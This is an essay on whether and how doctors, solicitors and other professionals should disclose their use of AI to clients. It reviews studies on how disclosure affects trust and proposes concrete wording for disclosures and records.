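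The technicians with automatic checking were no more skilled than the others, so they didn't deserve the extra credit they received. Kim and colleagues suggest that designers could present AI checks as routine quality control, and that patients may not need to see who started each check. This would be harmless if it only kept patients from misreading a sensible precaution, but misleading if it hid a technician's dependence on the AI.

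### Whether disclosure lowers trust in professionals

In most experiments, disclosing AI use lowers trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, apparently because they considered it a less legitimate way of working. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that, in their 13 experiments, trust fell by 16% for professors who disclosed using AI for grading and by 20% for graphic designers who disclosed using it. Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the drop.

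Doctors face a similar penalty. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. Participants rated the doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 out of 5 when the advertisement did not mention AI, and at 3.61 or 3.62 when it said the doctor used AI for treatment or diagnosis. Even mentioning AI for administration lowered the rating to 3.66. The effects are small, and an advertisement is an unusual place to learn about a doctor's methods.

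The effect was larger when people read that a doctor used "AI, such as ChatGPT" to evaluate symptoms and choose treatments. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) asked 1,762 American adults in June 2024 how likely they were to seek help from the doctor described, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.63 if the description said the doctor did not use AI, 0.50 if it didn't mention AI, 0.34 if it said the doctor used AI moderately, and 0.30 if extensively. Some patients may therefore suspect that their doctor uses AI if the doctor doesn't mention it. The descriptions did not explain what the doctor checked or how reliable the AI was, so participants had to guess.

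In the second experiment of *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), 570 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor. The AI either only highlighted features in images of the eye or also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor consulted it either while viewing the images or after making an independent assessment.

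| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| **No AI** | 5.17 |
| **AI highlighted features, alongside the images** | 5.51 |
| **AI highlighted features, after the doctor's own assessment** | 5.54 |
| **AI suggested a diagnosis, alongside the images** | 4.87 |
| **AI suggested a diagnosis, after the doctor's own assessment** | 5.35 |

Trust fell only when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis before forming a view. When the doctor judged first, trust was at least as high as with no AI. Participants explained that a wrong suggestion might bias the doctor, and several wanted the AI as an independent second opinion. They were young (25 on average) and not real patients, but the results suggest that people react to how a professional uses AI as well as to whether she uses it.

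### When a fall in trust is correct

Clients are right to trust a professional less when they learn something that makes the professional's word weaker evidence than it seemed. The dermatologist in the earlier example accepts 95% of the AI's correct answers and half of its wrong ones. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, about 2.7% of the answers she accepts are wrong. If a patient then learns that she passed on the AI's label without checking it, the chance that the label is wrong rises to 5%. The patient should trust the diagnosis somewhat less, and should trust the dermatologist much less if she implied that she had checked.

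An AI that schedules a doctor's appointments has no part in her diagnoses, so her use of it is no reason to doubt them. Some people in Reis and colleagues' study apparently did doubt a doctor's diagnoses for this reason, though they might reasonably have worried about their data.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which readers trusted a text equally whether or not its writer had used AI, but thought writers who had used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. Readers may have been right not to treat an AI-assisted text as proof of the writer's skill, but they were wrong if they concluded that the writer had none.

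The people in Chen and Cui's study were also partly right, because doctors can follow bad AI advice, as the Pakistani trial showed. But access to GPT-4 did not make physicians' diagnoses worse in Goh and colleagues' trial, so the evidence hardly justified such a large fall.

Participants in Schaffernak and colleagues' experiment had a good reason to prefer a doctor who forms a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, since that answer does influence experts. But in Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who read the AI's analysis first did at least as well as those who read it second. A doctor who reads the AI's analysis first because it works better may therefore lose some trust she deserves. She can tell patients about the results, but she should not hide the order.

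### Objections to disclosure

Professionals who disclose their AI use can lose clients' trust, while those who say nothing may keep it in full. In an article, Schilke and Reimann from the University of Arizona point out that silent users risk exposure, which damages trust even more than disclosure. But that risk may not be enough to make disclosure the better way to keep trust. If disclosure reduced clients' trust in a designer by 20% and exposure reduced it by 40%, she would lose less trust on average by staying silent if her chance of exposure was below one half.

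This argument supports a disclosure rule for the whole profession. Compulsory disclosure would not remove the loss of trust, according to Schilke and Reimann's results, but honest professionals would no longer lose clients to colleagues who use AI in the same way without saying so. It is a poor reason to stay silent, since a client whose trust depends on not knowing how the work was done has been misled.

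A doctor who uses AI to look something up and then makes her own judgment is using it as she would a book. *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a study of heart care, reports that an AI developer made this comparison, observing that doctors don't tell patients when they consult a book or the internet. Some patients also saw AI as just another tool, and one was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved." But the comparison fails when the AI makes the judgment, because patients assume that their doctor made the diagnosis.

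Clients may also ignore what they are told. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 189 of 850 respondents (22%) from their second experiment for failing questions about what the AI had done or when the doctor had used it, although the descriptions were deliberately subtle. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026), however, found that a one-line notice about AI made 40 news readers check an article's sources more often without measurably lowering their trust. A detailed notice increased checking further, but also lowered trust. The study was small, and patients can't check a diagnosis as readers can check a source, but it suggests that a disclosure is more useful if it gives people something to do.

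The most serious objection to disclosure is that it can transfer risk to the client. A clinic might warn patients that its AI can miss a melanoma and later argue that they accepted the risk by staying. For a patient who has no other clinic to go to, the warning only adds worry. Professionals should therefore tell clients who remains responsible and offer them something they can use, such as a second look by a dermatologist. Disclosure should never replace checks that the professional has promised to make.

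### Why "AI can make mistakes" does not help

A notice that the AI can make mistakes is true whether the AI is wrong once in ten cases or once in ten thousand. It also appears beside every answer, so it doesn't help patients tell which answers are wrong. A cautious patient may reject good advice because of the notice, and another may learn to ignore it.

People need to know when and how a system fails. *Asymmetric Trust Effects* cites Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), who found that feedback about a system's limitations and errors helped people avoid relying on it too much or using it too little. Focus groups described in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) also wanted more than just a label when AI had done substantial work.

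Even an accurate figure can mislead. In the earlier example of the clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, the AI is right about 90% of lesions of either kind. It calls 884 of 1,000 lesions harmless, and two of those are melanomas. If the clinic tells a patient whose lesion was labelled harmless that the AI is 90% accurate, she may think she has a 10% chance of melanoma. Her actual chance is about 0.2%, compared with about 16% for a patient whose lesion was labelled dangerous, so each patient needs the figure for the answer she received.

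### What developers must tell professionals

A dermatologist can't explain an AI's limits to patients if its developer hasn't explained them to her. She needs to know which patients, body sites and cameras the developer tested it on. A solicitor using a legal research system needs to know which courts it covers and the date of its newest judgment. Otherwise she can't honestly tell a client that she has searched the current law.

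Developers should also describe known failures in terms that professionals can recognise. If a developer reported that "in our test, the AI missed 6 of 20 melanomas under the nail", a dermatologist would know which patients to examine herself and what to say to them. "Performance may vary" and "AI can make mistakes" are too vague to help her with either.

Professionals need notice of AI updates before they take effect, including the date, the version number and the kinds of cases for which answers have changed. If an update makes the clinic's tests of the AI out of date, the dermatologist should stop quoting the results to patients.

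*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) argues that trusting an AI assistant also involves trusting its developer, whose interests may conflict with the user's. The paper calls for evidence to justify that trust from the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside bodies. The argument applies to professionals too, since a company that sells an AI has a reason to describe the AI's failures vaguely.

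Professionals may have to insist that AI sellers give them this information. The Law Society's *Generative AI*, a guide from the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, notes that no statute requires generative AI companies to audit their outputs for accuracy. It advises firms to examine the evidence and benchmarks behind a seller's claims, and to negotiate warranties.

### Rewriting a vague disclosure

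Suppose a dermatology clinic gives every patient this notice:

> We use AI to support our clinicians. AI can make mistakes, so please contact us if you have any concerns.

A patient with a patch on the ear cannot tell from this whether anyone but the AI has judged it. If the following is true, the dermatologist could say it instead:

> I examined the patch on your ear and thought it was harmless. An AI then analysed a photograph of it, without knowing my opinion, and gave the same answer. When we tested the AI on our adult patients, fewer than 1 in 100 of the patches it called harmless were melanomas, but we tested too few on ears to be sure it does as well there. I am responsible for this diagnosis, so if the patch grows, bleeds or changes colour, call the clinic and I will look at it again.

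In the first sentence, the dermatologist tells the patient what she did herself. She would have to say so if she had seen only the photograph. Had she just read the AI's label, she could not truthfully make that statement.

The second explains what the AI did and why its agreement counts as a second opinion. It also tells the patient that the AI analyzed only a photograph, which may prompt him to mention that the patch bled last week.

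In the third sentence, the dermatologist gives the error rate for the answer this patient received and a limit that applies to him. In the test, two of 884 "harmless" labels were missed melanomas, or 1 in 442, but a count that low could have been luck, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 120. She says "fewer than 1 in 100" because "1 in 442" would sound more exact than the test allows.

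The last sentence makes clear who is responsible for the diagnosis. It also gives the patient a way to act on the remaining uncertainty, so he isn't simply left with the risk.

Saying all this takes about 40 seconds per patient, or 20 minutes a day for 30 patients. She could put the test result in a leaflet to save time. Schaffernak and colleagues' results suggest that she would lose little or no trust by describing this order of work.

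### When a record is enough and when to tell the client

Current guidance leaves professionals to decide much of what they tell clients about AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued a warning notice in August 2026 after receiving 42 reports of possible AI misuse in a year, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026) contains no general duty to tell clients about AI, but it says solicitors remain accountable for all their work, must be able to justify their decisions, and must not mislead clients "by your own acts or omissions". A solicitor who only forwards an AI's answer, but lets the client believe she researched the question herself, could break that last rule without saying anything false.

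The Law Society's guide advises solicitors to agree with clients whether and how to use generative AI, and to tell them when and how they use it "where appropriate". If the software doesn't keep a history, solicitors should record its inputs, outputs and errors. The Law Society's earlier principles went further and recommended that firms ask for clients' consent before using AI, the news site Legal Futures reported in *Law Society: Solicitors must not use AI without clients' consent*.

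Medicine has even less settled guidance. Schaffernak and colleagues note that ethical and legal frameworks increasingly favour informing patients, but that doctors have no established standard for doing so. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* considered openness essential, but wanted to decide when and how to disclose. Kim and colleagues cite one ethical argument against telling patients about every use of AI. They also cite a proposal to match the level of disclosure to how independently the AI acts, how far its use departs from standard practice, whether patients deal with it directly, and the clinical risk.

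These criteria are sensible, and the SRA's rule against misleading clients suggests also asking whether the client, without being told, would be wrong about who did the work. If an AI formats a letter that the dermatologist dictated, or finds judgments that a solicitor then reads and assesses herself, a file record is enough, because the client is right to believe that the professional did the thinking. The professional should still answer honestly if the client asks.

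A professional must tell her client if an AI made the decision, or if she adopted its recommendation without forming her own view. She should also tell the client if the AI has a known weakness on that kind of case, or if knowing about its use could change what the client decides. If no doctor will review an AI's assessment of a patient, he should be told before the assessment, while he can still ask for an appointment. A solicitor should discuss the use of AI with her client before she enters confidential papers into an AI system, because the Solicitors Regulation Authority warns that entering them into a public system will likely breach confidentiality and may permanently waive legal privilege.

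A useful record includes the AI's version, what the professional gave the AI, what it answered, and what she checked and changed. Suppose a developer announces in March that the version released in January misread photographs from one type of camera. A hospital with such records can find the patients whose photographs the AI may have misread, tell them, and invite them back.
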